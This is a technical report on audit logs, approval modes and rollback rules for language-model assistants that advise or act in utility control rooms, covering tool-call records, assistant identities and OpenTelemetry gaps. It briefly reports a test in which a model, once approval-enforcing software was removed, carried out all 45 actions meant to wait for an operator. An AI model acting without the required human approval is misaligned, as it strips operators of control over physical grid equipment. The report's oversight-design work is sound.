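# Audit Logs and Rollback Rules for Language Models That Advise or Act in Utility Control Rooms

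## How control rooms work and where language models enter them

A control room is the staffed centre from which a utility monitors and operates its network in real time. Electricity utilities run lines, substations and generators from them, and water utilities run pumps, valves and reservoirs. Since about 2024, research laboratories, software vendors and a few grid organisations have been adding language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to control-room tools. Some only answer questions or suggest actions, while others can make changes by calling other software. An audit log lets an investigator establish later what the model was given, what it produced and who made the decision. Rollback rules set out how staff reverse an action and when they take away a model's authority to act.

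### The operator's shift

The operator is the qualified person on shift who decides on control actions and issues them. On an electricity network, the operator keeps supply equal to demand from moment to moment, holds voltages and line flows within limits, and prepares for whatever might fail next. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) breaks a single decision into steps. The operator takes in a measurement, judges whether it is abnormal, looks for the cause, and works out what would happen if the condition persisted. The operator then finds the procedure that applies, simulates the options, consults colleagues, issues an instruction and checks that it worked. Experienced people often shorten this process by recognising a situation they have met before, which the psychologist Gary Klein called recognition-primed decision-making.

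Most of what the operator sees comes from SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects field measurements and sends commands to equipment, such as an order to open a breaker. Small computers at substations report which breakers are open, how much power each line carries and what the voltage is. These readings refresh every 4 to 10 seconds, according to Choi and colleagues. SCADA is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

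Electricity control rooms add an energy management system, which computes quantities that no instrument measures. Its first task is state estimation. Field data can be incomplete or contradictory. For example, a line may show a flow of 58 MW while the breakers at both ends register as open. The state estimator compares all the measurements with a model of the network and calculates the voltages and flows that fit best, usually within a minute. Other programs start from this estimate. Power-flow software calculates how power would divide among the lines under given conditions, and contingency analysis repeats the calculation, removing one network element at a time. The distinction between measurements and estimates matters for any later inquiry, because the same line can have a legitimate figure of each kind for its flow at the same moment.

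The main reason people want help from AI in control rooms is the amount of information operators have to handle. Choi and colleagues count about eight monitors at an operator's desk, besides the wall displays. They estimate that operators at ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, normally face about 1,000 alarms a day, and could have faced more than 100,000 a day during the winter storm of February 2021. North American operators also work under standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) puts the full set at 1,926 pages, not counting regional manuals and the utility's own procedures.

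### What the room already records

Investigators of a network disturbance can draw on several kinds of records. Sequence-of-events recorders in substations log the time of each breaker opening and each operation of a protective relay (a device that automatically disconnects faulty equipment), usually to the millisecond, so that engineers can put a cascade of trips in order. A measurement archive, called a historian, stores SCADA values for months or years. Many historians save space by keeping a new value only when it differs enough from the last one. The SCADA system also logs alarms and commands, normally with the console or user account that issued each command. Telephone and radio recorders capture what operators say to power plants, field crews and neighbouring control rooms. Operators also keep a log of what they did and, with varying care, why they did it.

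In the eGridGPT report, Choi and colleagues note that operators must already document and justify the actions they choose. The supporting material includes measurement data, study findings or network models, and an account of how the operators reached agreement. The report argues that this duty should extend to decisions based on generative AI.

These records cover what equipment did and what people said, typed or commanded. None of them includes the text that one program assembles and passes to another, which makes up most of a language-model system's activity.

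### Language models, prompts, retrieval and tool calls

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The pick often involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers. The model can also produce a fluent but false answer, called a hallucination. A release from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), carried by AZoM in July 2026, attributes such errors to this training on probabilities. The models of 2026 are far better at calculation and programming than those of 2024, but training ends before a model goes into service, so information about this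 morning's outages has to be supplied with the question.

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. The operator's question may be a small part of it. The rest can include standing instructions from the developer, earlier turns of the conversation, and measurements that software inserts. Slides from NREL (2025), the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, show a sample exchange in which an operator asks how far the flow on a transmission path could rise. The sample answer gives 1,224 MW, but the present flow and rating it lists, 2,453 MW and 3,675 MW, differ by 1,222 MW. The discrepancy is harmless in a demonstration, but in a real case an investigator would need the exact numbers in the prompt to tell whether the flow had changed between two readings or the model had subtracted wrongly.

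Retrieval finds documents or data and puts them into the prompt. Typically, software cuts a library of procedures into passages, compares each passage with the question and inserts the few that match best. The eGridGPT report lists operational logs, analysis reports and training documents among the material a utility could supply this way. Retrieval suits a control room with thousands of pages of rules, but the model receives only what the search selects. If the search ranks last year's version of a procedure above the current one, the answer may accurately follow the old version.

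A tool call is a structured request by the model for other software to do something, such as run a power-flow study. The model produces text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs. A separate program reads that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. Choi and colleagues describe a chain of tool calls that begins when an operator asks for a stability study. The system writes a short program that fetches the files and starts the study. When the results show cascading outages, the system writes a second program to test whether different generator settings or a switching operation would prevent them. Every step in that chain is a calculation, but other tool calls have side effects, which are changes outside the conversation, from sending a notification to moving equipment. In this report, "the assistant" means the model, prompts,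 retrieval and tools together.

### Systems in use and on trial in late 2026

The best-documented design is eGridGPT, which NREL (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies) published in May 2024. It works in advisory mode, meaning that a person must decide on and commit each action the model proposes. According to Choi and colleagues, an operator stays in the final decision because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot implement its own suggestions.

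The eGridGPT workflow has eleven steps. The system combines the operator's question with live data from SCADA, state estimation and contingency analysis. The model drafts suggestions, which stay hidden while a digital twin, a simulation of the network fed with real measurements, tests them. The operator can add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and run the simulation again. A further filter removes options that could cause serious disruption, and the operator chooses from those that remain. This filtering is sensible, but a recording of the screen would omit every discarded suggestion. The designers planned audit logs that would record the time and source (eGridGPT or operator) of each outcome. Their published results are narrower than the design. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, to match equipment names between operating and planning models of the grid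 within minutes, a task that usually takes staff several weeks. This is useful office work, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the system's advice during an emergency.

*Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a December 2025 slide presentation by Kroposki, shows the laboratory's alarm tool, SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool), working through a worsening event. When measurements vanish from many substations, the tool prompts a person to approve or decline restarting the communication link. It does the same for re-running the power flow when lines overload, and for redispatching generation when frequency falls. The tool is advisory in this example because a person answers each prompt, but approving a new power flow run only starts a calculation, while approving a redispatch changes what power plants produce. According to Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026),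 by June 2026 the tool was running on a model housed on the laboratory's own premises, with funding from the US Department of Energy. Choi lists confidential training data, extreme cases absent from training, and utilities' refusal to use cloud services under NERC's security rules among the remaining hurdles.

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs most of the state's transmission grid, has come closest to using a language model in daily work. Its assistant, Genie, from the vendor Open Access Technology International (OATI), handles outage requests, in which the owners of lines and power plants ask to take equipment out of service. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the manual work, in which staff read each request, look up similar past outages and calculate the effects. Genie divides this work among several agents,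 model-driven programs with one task each. One picks out keywords and flags discrepancies, another searches for similar past outages, and others compile nightly reports. In July 2025 staff were still testing the agents one by one, and integration was planned for December. The *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* also calls the project a pilot.

*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's article on OATI's own site about a 2026 conference panel, says that the vendor's Genie system is now live in production and analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. The system is advisory, because reviewers see the evidence and keep final authority. Khuhro gives a figure of about 40 analyst hours for a day's requests, but this isn't comparable with the eight minutes because analysts still review the results. The article doesn't report how many hours they now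 spend or how often the system's flags are wrong. Most of the work is planning for the following day, although one agent monitors critical outages continuously and sends alerts, which are mild side effects.

PNNL's work is still experimental. The laboratory introduced ChatGrid, a program that answers plain-language questions about the grid, in February 2024, and published a report on language models for grid operations in May 2025. In May 2026 it announced a wider programme, housed at first in its control-room simulator, and in July it added a partnership with Amazon Web Services to test AI tools there. The stated aim is to sort information so that a human can decide. At the panel Khuhro describes, PNNL's Alex Anderson presented agents that check for overloaded lines, look at generator settings, call conventional power-flow software and re-run contingency analysis on any action they recommend.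 Anderson also warned that stale data lead to invalid answers.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much further utilities have gone. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 Connecticut's attorney general and a ratepayer advocate asked state regulators to find out whether AI is helping to manage electric, gas and water systems there. The utilities might struggle to answer in detail. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), published by the trade outlet Utility Dive on 22 October, one expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, in an article that also covers demand forecasting and maintenance, but it is consistent with the records that control rooms keep.

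### A constructed example: the overloaded line

Suppose two parallel transmission lines carry power out of a region. One trips, and its share of the power shifts to the remaining paths. The surviving line now carries 212 MW. Its normal limit is 200 MW, but it can carry up to 230 MW for 30 minutes before the conductors become too hot. The operator therefore has half an hour to reduce the line's flow by at least 12 MW.

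An assistant in advisory mode proposes lowering one generator by 40 MW, while generators elsewhere make up the difference. Power spreads over every available path, so the line does not get the whole benefit. Each megawatt taken off this generator removes 0.35 MW from the line:

212 MW − (0.35 × 40 MW) = 212 MW − 14 MW = 198 MW

The result is 2 MW under the normal limit. The smallest reduction that would work is 12 ÷ 0.35, or about 34.3 MW, so the proposal leaves a small margin for error.

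The assistant got the 212 MW from SCADA or the state estimator, the two limits from a table of line ratings that the retrieval step found, and the factor of 0.35 from a power-flow study that the model requested through a tool call. The factor needs the most care because it depends on which lines are in service, so a study run before the trip would have given a different figure.

Suppose the operator accepts the proposal and calls the power plant. The sequence-of-events recorder shows the trip. The historian shows the line at 212 MW and, minutes later, the generator 40 MW lower and the line near 198 MW. The voice recording has the instruction, and the log has an entry such as "reduced generation to relieve overload". From these, an investigator could tell that someone gave an order and that it worked. The records would not show which ratings table the assistant used, whether the study came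 before or after the trip, or whether the assistant had first suggested something else. They would look the same if the operator had worked out the 40 MW without the assistant. If the operator had rejected the proposal and chosen a different generator, the records would contain no sign of the proposal.

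## Advisory and execution modes

In the overloaded-line example, the operator accepted a proposal to lower a generator by 40 MW and called the power plant. The assistant's software could instead have sent the new setting to the plant directly. The flow on the line would have fallen by the same 14 MW, and the historian would have recorded nearly the same measurements. But nobody on shift would have decided on the reduction, so an investigator would need a different kind of record to find out who authorised it.

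### One test for both modes

In advisory mode, which eGridGPT uses, a person must make a separate decision on each action the model proposes before it takes effect. In execution mode, the model's output can cause an action without a separate human decision on that action. An action here means a tool call with a side effect, so the distinction doesn't apply to reading a measurement, which normally changes nothing.

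A decision is separate if the person makes it about a specific proposal and is free to refuse. The proposal has to include which generator to adjust, by how much and when. A supervisor's general permission from last month doesn't count as a separate decision, and neither does silence.

An action is advisory if it would not happen without an operator's approval, even if software carries it out. For example, a 40 MW reduction that software sends only after the operator clicks "approve" is advisory. If the software would send the reduction without approval, it is in execution mode, even when an operator is watching and agrees.

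### Levels of automation

Engineers were classifying ways of sharing control between people and computers long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, and their ten-level scale is still the usual starting point. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 10 it decides and acts without involving the human at all. Four levels in the middle matter most in a control room:

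| Level | Number on the ten-level scale | If the operator does nothing | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | 4 | Nothing happens | Advisory |
| Act if approved | 5 | Nothing happens | Advisory |
| Act unless vetoed | 6 | The action goes ahead | Execution |
| Act and report | 7 | The action has already happened | Execution |

The boundary between advisory and execution modes falls between levels 5 and 6. Levels 8 and 9 differ from level 7 mainly in how much the computer reports to the human after acting. At level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 only if its program calls for a report. Both would be hard to justify in a control room, because operators have to know the network's current state before they can plan their next move.

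*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a single automation rating poorly describes a system that does several jobs. The Electric Power Research Institute's alarm assistant, aLLarMa, mostly acquires and analyses information. According to EPRI (2026), it answers plain-English questions about alarms and network data, picks out critical alarms and produces summaries. eGridGPT also reaches the third stage because it proposes actions.

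Whether a system is in advisory or execution mode depends on the last stage, carrying out the action. Automating the earlier stages can still affect the result. If an assistant leaves an important alarm out of a summary, the operator may make a poor decision, though it is still entirely the operator's own. An advisory system can therefore contribute to an accident, so its log needs to show what it left out.

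More recent scales deal with AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Here, "operator" means any user who directs an agent, not the person on shift.) At the approver level, the agent asks for consent only in specified risky situations, so a product at that level would take some actions in advisory mode and others in execution mode. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises. A product's level is a reasonable basis for deciding how much scrutiny it needs, but an investigator can't use it to determine whether a person had to approve a particular breaker operation.

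The electricity industry already uses the word "mode" in this context. The third chapter of NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI has a section headed "Modes of Operation", and some conventional control software lets a utility choose between automatic and manual operation.

### The same function in both modes

Restoration software on local distribution networks is a well-documented comparison, although it involves no language model. When a tree brings down part of a feeder, the line that supplies a group of streets, a protective device cuts the power. The software locates the fault, opens the switches on either side of it, and then closes a switch to a neighbouring feeder to restore power to customers beyond the damage. The industry calls this fault location, isolation and service restoration, or FLISR.

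Oracle's *Manage Fault Location Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* (2021) describes three settings: automatic, manual and disabled. In manual mode, the software prepares a plan, and the operator can choose an alternative or edit the steps before any switch operates. In automatic mode, the software itself sends the switching commands through SCADA, but only on feeders that the utility has set up for automatic operation, and only if the plan would not overload other equipment. If it finds an overload, it stops and leaves the plan for the operator to review, so the same setting can lead to automatic execution for one fault and only a proposed plan for another.

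Execution mode appeals mainly because it is faster. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), automated restoration typically took less than a minute, while restoration that an operator had to validate could take five minutes or more. The report covers 266 restorations between April 2013 and March 2014 and compares each with an estimate of what would have happened without the software. Automated switching cut the number of customers interrupted by about 55%, compared with 35% for manually validated switching.

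Part of that gap arises because the department counted only interruptions longer than five minutes, so restoring power in six minutes instead of one was enough to put customers in the count. The gap in total minutes of interruption was much smaller, at 53% against 47%. The comparison was also between different utilities. CenterPoint in Houston required manual validation, while Duke, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company ran fully automated systems. The figures support the claim that automation is faster, but they don't isolate how much time the human decision added.

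In an experiment with thirty people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared divisions of labour between people and automation in a simulated control task. Automating the implementation of decisions improved performance in normal conditions, but people recovered less well when the automation failed. Guidance on AI from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners also warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need during a system failure.

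Whether human review is worth the delay depends on the time available. A delay of a few minutes matters a great deal when thousands of customers are without power and the switching is routine. In the overloaded-line example, the operator had thirty minutes, so the same delay would have mattered little.

### Why mode belongs to the tool call

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant with nine tools, built for a simulation of the Greek transmission network. The model can fetch measurements, read notifications, look up the network layout and run an hourly snapshot simulation without approval. It needs the operator's approval to simulate the loss of a line or to start either of two forecasting programs. None of the tools switches equipment, and the surrounding software rejects requests for any other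 tool.

A single conversation can include a measurement that the model reads freely, a simulation that waits for approval, and a switching request that is never carried out. Calling the whole product "advisory" or "autonomous" would hide these differences. The snapshot simulation counts as read-only because the assistant's software requests it without saving the result, not because of the type of calculation involved.

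The mode is set by the design of the system, not by the model. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the software that enforces approval, the same model carried out every action in all 45 test runs that should have waited for a person. Feng and colleagues argue more generally that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action, and a simple one can be allowed to run unattended. The improvement in models since 2024 is therefore not in itself a reason to move a task into execution mode.

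Even assigning a mode to each tool may be too coarse. A utility could let an assistant lower a generator's output by up to 5 MW on its own and require approval for anything larger. A 4 MW request and a 40 MW request would then use the same tool in different modes. The log should record each call's mode and the rule that determined it, because the settings may have changed since the command was sent.

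Some decisions should be off limits to language models in both advisory and execution modes. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They mean physical safety, such as preventing injury or damage to equipment. Their guidance places language models mainly in business networks, where they may work on data exported from operational technology (OT). The guidance would rule out giving a model control of a protective relay, but it leaves open many tasks between answering questions and making safety decisions.

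### Hard cases

If the assistant drafts a switching order, the written sequence of steps for opening and closing equipment, and the operator issues it word for word, the assistant is in advisory mode because the draft has no force until the operator issues it. This would still be advisory mode if the operator signed the order after four seconds without reading it, although the human check would then be worth very little. The classification depends on whether the operator's approval was required, not on how much attention the operator paid. To judge that attention, an investigator would need the draft, the final order and the time between them.

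An assistant that can send a switching order straight to a field crew's tablets is in execution mode unless a qualified person in the control room must release the order first. The crew may refuse a step that looks dangerous, but their job is to carry out the switching safely. They don't normally have the measurements or the authority to decide whether the network should have a different layout.

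A forecasting model is in execution mode when its output leads to instructions that no person decided on. Machine-learning forecasts are an established part of grid operations, and ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) discusses them alongside tools that advise operators. Many grid organisations also run a dispatch program about every five minutes, which calculates how much each power plant should produce and sends out the instructions. If a model's demand forecast goes directly into that program and is 400 MW too high, the program will tell plants to produce about 400 MW too much, without anyone having decided on those instructions.

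If a person must accept the forecast before the program can use it, supplying the forecast is an advisory action. Conventional automation then issues the instructions, using the approved forecast. However, a dispatch program combines a forecast with many other inputs, including generator prices and line limits, and the test sets no threshold for how much the forecast must influence an instruction to count as its cause. The log can at least record which forecast each run used, so that engineers can repeat the calculation with a corrected forecast.

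A veto window puts the assistant in execution mode because it can act without a decision from the operator. For example, the assistant announces that it will lower a generator's output in 60 seconds unless the operator objects. The operator is on the telephone to another control room, the minute passes, and the command goes out. This would still be execution mode if the operator had read the message and deliberately let the time run out. The log should say "no objection received", never "approved", and record when the message appeared and whether anyone acknowledged it.

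The approval in the system that Mylonas and colleagues built also has a time limit, five minutes by default. When the time runs out, the permission to act expires and the tool doesn't run. A long telephone call would therefore block the action, whereas under a veto rule the action would go ahead.

Oracle lets an operator run a restoration plan one step at a time or request execution of the whole sheet, so one approval can cover twenty switching steps. Step-by-step operation is plainly advisory. Approval of the whole sheet is also advisory, provided the operator could see all twenty steps and the software does exactly those steps, because the operator has still decided on each step, though all at once.

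This reasoning weakens as the plan runs. If each step takes two minutes, the last one happens about forty minutes after the decision, and another line may have tripped by then. In that case, the operator approved step 20 for a network whose state has since changed. The test is unclear here, so a utility has to state which changes cancel the approval. The classification is clearer if a language model can rewrite step 12 after receiving the result of step 11. The operator approved the goal but not the new step, so the new step runs in execution mode.

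The "read-only" query is a case where the label can mislead. Suppose the assistant asks the historian for a year of readings, at four-second intervals, from 5,000 measuring points:

31,536,000 seconds ÷ 4 × 5,000 = about 39 billion values

A query can slow a server so much that the trend displays on operators' screens stop updating. Even if the query alters no data, it has a side effect that nobody decided on, so it runs in execution mode. The same request might cause no trouble on an idle server at night, so no one can determine its mode from its wording alone. A cap on query size would help more than asking the operator to approve every reading. CISA and ASD's ACSC set this kind of limit in a fictional example about generator maintenance, where data collection may use no more than 80% of network bandwidth.

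A notification and the response to it are separate actions and can take place in different modes. Suppose the assistant detects a possible transformer fault and messages the maintenance desk, and a crew drives out. Sending the message was itself an action, and it took place in execution mode if no one had to approve it. Mylonas and colleagues likewise include triggering a notification among the actions that require approval. The crew's journey took place in advisory mode if a dispatcher read the message and chose to send them, but in execution mode if software turned the message into a work order and assigned the nearest crew.

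In a common arrangement between advisory and execution modes, the dispatcher is formally allowed to refuse the model's messages but in practice treats every one as an instruction. If the records show that the dispatcher has sent a crew after each of the last 300 messages, usually within seconds, the utility should treat the arrangement as execution mode when it decides what to log.

### What execution mode adds to the log

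In advisory mode, the approval links an action to a named person, a time and a specific proposal, and investigators can interview that person. In execution mode, there is no such approval and no approver to interview. The SCADA log shows which account issued the command, but the account belongs to software. Investigators can ask the model afterwards why it acted, but its answer is newly generated text, which may not match what led to the original output.

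The log therefore has to record the general permission that replaced a decision, and evidence that the action stayed within it. It also has to record the condition of the network before and after the action. There is some precedent in conventional software, as Oracle's restoration program saves the conditions from before a fault so that engineers can study the event later. The log should record the command and its result as separate events, because a plant may receive an instruction and fail to follow it.

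The table shows how this applies to the overloaded line if the assistant sent the 40 MW reduction without asking. The times, the permission and the generator's output are invented.

| Item | Usual record in advisory mode | What execution mode adds | Entry for the overloaded line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who approved the proposal, and when | The permission under which the model acted, who gave it, what it covers and when it ends | Shift supervisor's permission, valid 06:00 to 18:00, to lower this generator by up to 50 MW when a line exceeds its normal limit |
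| Limits in force | The limits on the operator's screen | Each limit that the software checked, its value at that moment and the result | Line: 200 MW normally, 230 MW for 30 minutes. Largest permitted reduction: 50 MW. Request: 40 MW, within the limit |
| State before and after | The measurements behind the proposal | A snapshot immediately before the command and another once the equipment has responded | 14:06: line at 212 MW, generator at 310 MW, parallel line out. 14:12: line at 198 MW, generator at 270 MW |
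| Prepared way back | Often nothing, because the operator works out a reversal if one becomes necessary | The reversing action, the conditions for using it and who may start it, all in the log before the command goes out | Raise the generator by 40 MW, on the operator's order, after the parallel line returns. Doing so earlier would put the line back at about 212 MW |

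## Recording prompts, outputs and tool calls

Execution mode adds the permission, limits and measurements to the log, but these help an investigator only if they are linked to the output that led to the command. The session record provides that link by connecting, in time order, the prompts, outputs, tool calls, approvals and results for one task, such as relieving one overloaded line. The prompt trail is the part of the session record that contains everything the model received and returned.

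One question from an operator usually leads to several prompts, because the model receives a longer prompt after each tool call. A log with only the question and the final answer omits most of what the model received, so each model call needs its own entry.

### The prompt trail

System instructions are the standing text that developers put ahead of every conversation. They might tell the assistant to suggest changing generation before it suggests switching lines. An investigator looking at an odd proposal needs to see them to tell whether the model followed an instruction or departed from one. Developers edit this text often, so each log entry needs a version number, and someone has to keep the full text of every version so that investigators can look up the one in use at the time.

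The operator's text should be recorded exactly as typed. If generator G7 is running at 310 MW, "take G7 down to 40" means reducing its output to 40 MW, while "take G7 down 40" means reducing it to 270 MW. If the operator speaks, the record needs both the transcript the model received and a link to the audio, because speech recognition can turn "fifteen" into "fifty".

Earlier conversation is harder to record correctly because the operator's screen usually shows all of it, while the model may receive only part. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once (its context window), and software keeps within that limit by dropping old messages or replacing them with a summary. Suppose the operator typed at 13:20 that G7 had to stay above 280 MW because of a pump repair. By 14:06 the software has cut that message, and the assistant proposes 270 MW. An investigator with only the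 screen history would conclude that the model failed to follow the instruction, when the message was missing from its input. The record therefore has to hold the conversation as the software sent it to the model, with a list of what the software cut or summarised and the rule it applied.

Text can also be lost during logging, because logging software often shortens long entries. Unlike a cut made before the model call, which can change the answer, this loss only damages the evidence. Comparing the token count for each call with the length of the saved text helps to tell the two apart. If the count is 30,000 and the saved text comes to 8,000 tokens, the log is incomplete.

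The model identifier needs two fields, the name the software requested and the exact version that produced the output, because the requested name may be a general one that the provider later points at a newer version. A utility that runs a model on its own premises can also save a checksum, which is a short code computed from the model file and changes if the file does.

The prompt also includes descriptions of the tools available for that call, which show whether the model could have requested something better. If it proposed lowering a generator's output when opening a line would have been safer, it may have had no tool for studying line openings.

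Sampling settings control how the software picks each token. The main one is temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values make less probable ones more likely to be picked. Other settings limit the choice to a short list of candidates or fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw. Recording these settings helps an investigator judge whether a strange answer was a rare draw or the model's most likely output. A hosted service may not let customers choose them, in which case the record should show that the provider set them.

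The record should include both the raw output, exactly as the model returned it, and the displayed output that reached the operator's screen, since software may have removed parts, rounded numbers or turned text into a table. With both versions, an investigator can tell whether a missing option was absent from the model's output or lost before display, for example in a filter like eGridGPT's. The record should also give the reason the model stopped, because an answer cut off at its length limit may list only three of five affected substations and still look complete.

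### Tool calls

Tool calls need more fields than text does, because the request, the execution and the physical result can all differ.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Proposed arguments | What inputs did the model request? |
| Validated arguments | What inputs did the tool run with, after software had checked or changed them? |
| Refusal | Which requests never ran, under which rule, and what message went back to the model? |
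| Order and parent step | Which model output led to this call? |
| Start and end times | Did the call run before or after the network changed? |
| Raw result | What did the tool return, before any shortening for the prompt? |
| Errors and retries | Did the call fail first, and what changed before the next attempt? |
| Command identifier | Which SCADA event and which measured response belong to this call? |

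Software between the model and the tool often converts units, fills in missing values or trims a number to a permitted range. If the model requests a 60 MW reduction and the software trims it to 50 MW, the log needs the 60 MW figure to show the model's error and the 50 MW figure to show what happened at the power plant.

Logs should include refused tool calls, which are easy to lose because nothing runs. *PowerDAG* (Badmus and Pandey, 2026) describes an assistant for studies of local distribution networks. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks whether the necessary earlier steps are done. If they aren't, it blocks the call, leaves the stored network data unchanged and sends the model a message about what to do first. That message becomes part of the next prompt, so the prompt trail is incomplete without it. The refusal entry should also give the version of the rule and the values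 the software compared, because a later change to the rule could otherwise make the decision impossible to explain.

The same work gives a reason not to rely on a tool's report of success alone. If the model runs a power-flow calculation without first updating the network data, the program still runs without error and reports success, and the model continues with a wrong result. The tool's log entry therefore has to identify the network data it used.

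Retries can change the meaning of a result. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in which a model calls conventional programs for power-flow and contingency studies. When a result fails its checks, the system can switch to another algorithm or loosen the program's tolerances, which set how closely a solution must balance. This is reasonable, but an investigator who sees only the final result wouldn't know that it came from a looser calculation. The prototype stores the program's options, the tool versions, the time and the outcome of the checks with each result. Its design also requires every number in an answer to match a field in a stored tool result, so an investigator can quickly identify numbers that came from somewhere else.

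A timeout shows only that no reply arrived. The plant may still have received the command and acted on it. If the software resends the command "lower G7 by 40 MW", the generator could end up 80 MW lower. The record should show both attempts and list the result of the first as unknown until measurements show whether the plant carried it out.

The parent step links a call to the model output that requested it. Order alone can't establish this link, because an assistant can run several calls at once and the results may come back in a different order. Reviewers also need start and end times to compare a study with network events, such as the trip in the overloaded-line example.

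The command identifier links the session record to the records that control rooms already keep. Without it, an investigator has to match a tool call at 14:07:51 to a SCADA command at 14:07:52 by time alone, and the match becomes doubtful if the dispatch program was also sending instructions to the same generator. The gateway, the software that passes commands from the assistant to SCADA, can give each command a number and write it to both logs. Many field protocols have no space for such a number, so matching the command to the measured change in output may still depend on time and equipment name.

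### A separate identity for the assistant

The assistant needs its own account, not one shared with operators or other software. If it uses the operator's login, the SCADA log records its commands as the operator's. An investigator could not tell which commands the operator entered and which the assistant sent, and the operator could be blamed for a command that nobody on shift had decided on.

Control rooms have long used software accounts for dispatch programs, data historians and restoration software. A similar problem arises if the assistant shares one of these accounts, because the log may not show which software caused a fault. Investigators need to know, since engineers can usually trace a conventional program's rules and repeat its calculation, while an inquiry into the assistant starts with the prompt. A separate account also lets the utility block the assistant without stopping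 the dispatch program.

The record of each action should name the assistant that acted and the person, if any, for whom it acted, as in "Assistant 1, for the operator at desk 3". Either name alone could mislead. In systems with several agents, each agent needs its own identity. GridMind, for example, has a planner, a coordinator and two specialist agents. If all four shared a name, an error by the planner in assigning a task would look like an error by a specialist. The identity should stay the same when the model changes, with the model version in its own field, so that investigators can compare the assistant's behaviour before and after an update.

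Proof of identity comes from the account and its credentials, which the receiving system checks. A name in a log isn't proof, because any program can write "Assistant 1" into a text field.

### What OpenTelemetry records and leaves out

Software teams can already record linked steps with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data so that programs from different vendors can produce compatible records. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of its parent span and a trace identifier that it shares with every other span in the same task. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the task as a tree.

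For the overloaded line, the top span would cover the whole task, and each model call, retrieval and tool execution would have its own span below it. All the spans would share a trace identifier, and the parent identifiers would show which step led to which. The format therefore records the order and timing of a session well.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies which fields to record for a model call and what to name them. The software leaves out the fields that matter most to an investigator unless someone turns them on.

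| Part of the session record | Field in the conventions | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model and responding model | Yes, separately | Yes, where available |
| Temperature, length limit and similar settings | Yes | Yes, where available |
| Token counts and reason for stopping | Yes | Yes, where available |
| System instructions, messages and outputs | Yes | No |
| Descriptions of the available tools | Yes | No |
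| Tool name and call identifier | Yes | Yes, where available |
| Tool arguments and results | Yes | No |
| Retrieved documents | Identifier and relevance score | No |
| Refusal or approval of a tool call | None specific to it | No |
| SCADA command identifier | None | No |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the log for the overloaded line would show which model answered, that it did so three times, how many tokens it used and that it ran a study. It would leave out the question, the 0.35 factor and the 40 MW proposal, because such content is often large and sensitive. That default suits a shop's customer-service chatbot, but a control room has to turn these fields on.

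Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software can either write prompts, outputs and tool calls into the spans or store the text separately and leave a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, partly because the utility can then restrict who reads the text. Separate storage suits a control room, but the conventions don't yet define a common way to write the reference. A utility should follow the references from a few sessions to check that the text is there.

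A refused tool call needs a custom log entry because the convention for tools describes only calls that are executed. If content recording is off, the log also omits the model output that requested the call, so the refusal could leave almost no trace. The format allows extra fields, so the utility can add its own for the rule, the decision and the command identifier.

Three further settings can damage a record without producing an error. Tracing systems often save only a sample of traces to reduce cost, but a control room needs them all. The conventions also let software shorten messages or alter them before storage, for example to remove names, so the log should mark every such change. Finally, many assistants display an answer word by word as the model produces it, so an operator might act on the first half before the second half appears. The version of the conventions published before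 they moved elsewhere had only a placeholder for recording these partial outputs.

The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry has moved those for generative AI to a separate repository (*Moved*). According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, the move came with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions, and the new repository still listed the generative AI conventions as "Development". The database vendor Greptime (May 2026) found no public timetable for a stable version. It said the core ideas had settled but warned that field names and structures could still change.

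Older software may also keep using old field names by default, so two assistants in one control room could log the same event under different names. Each record should include the version of the conventions it follows. A utility can use the format now, but it should keep its own list of required fields and test for them after every software update.

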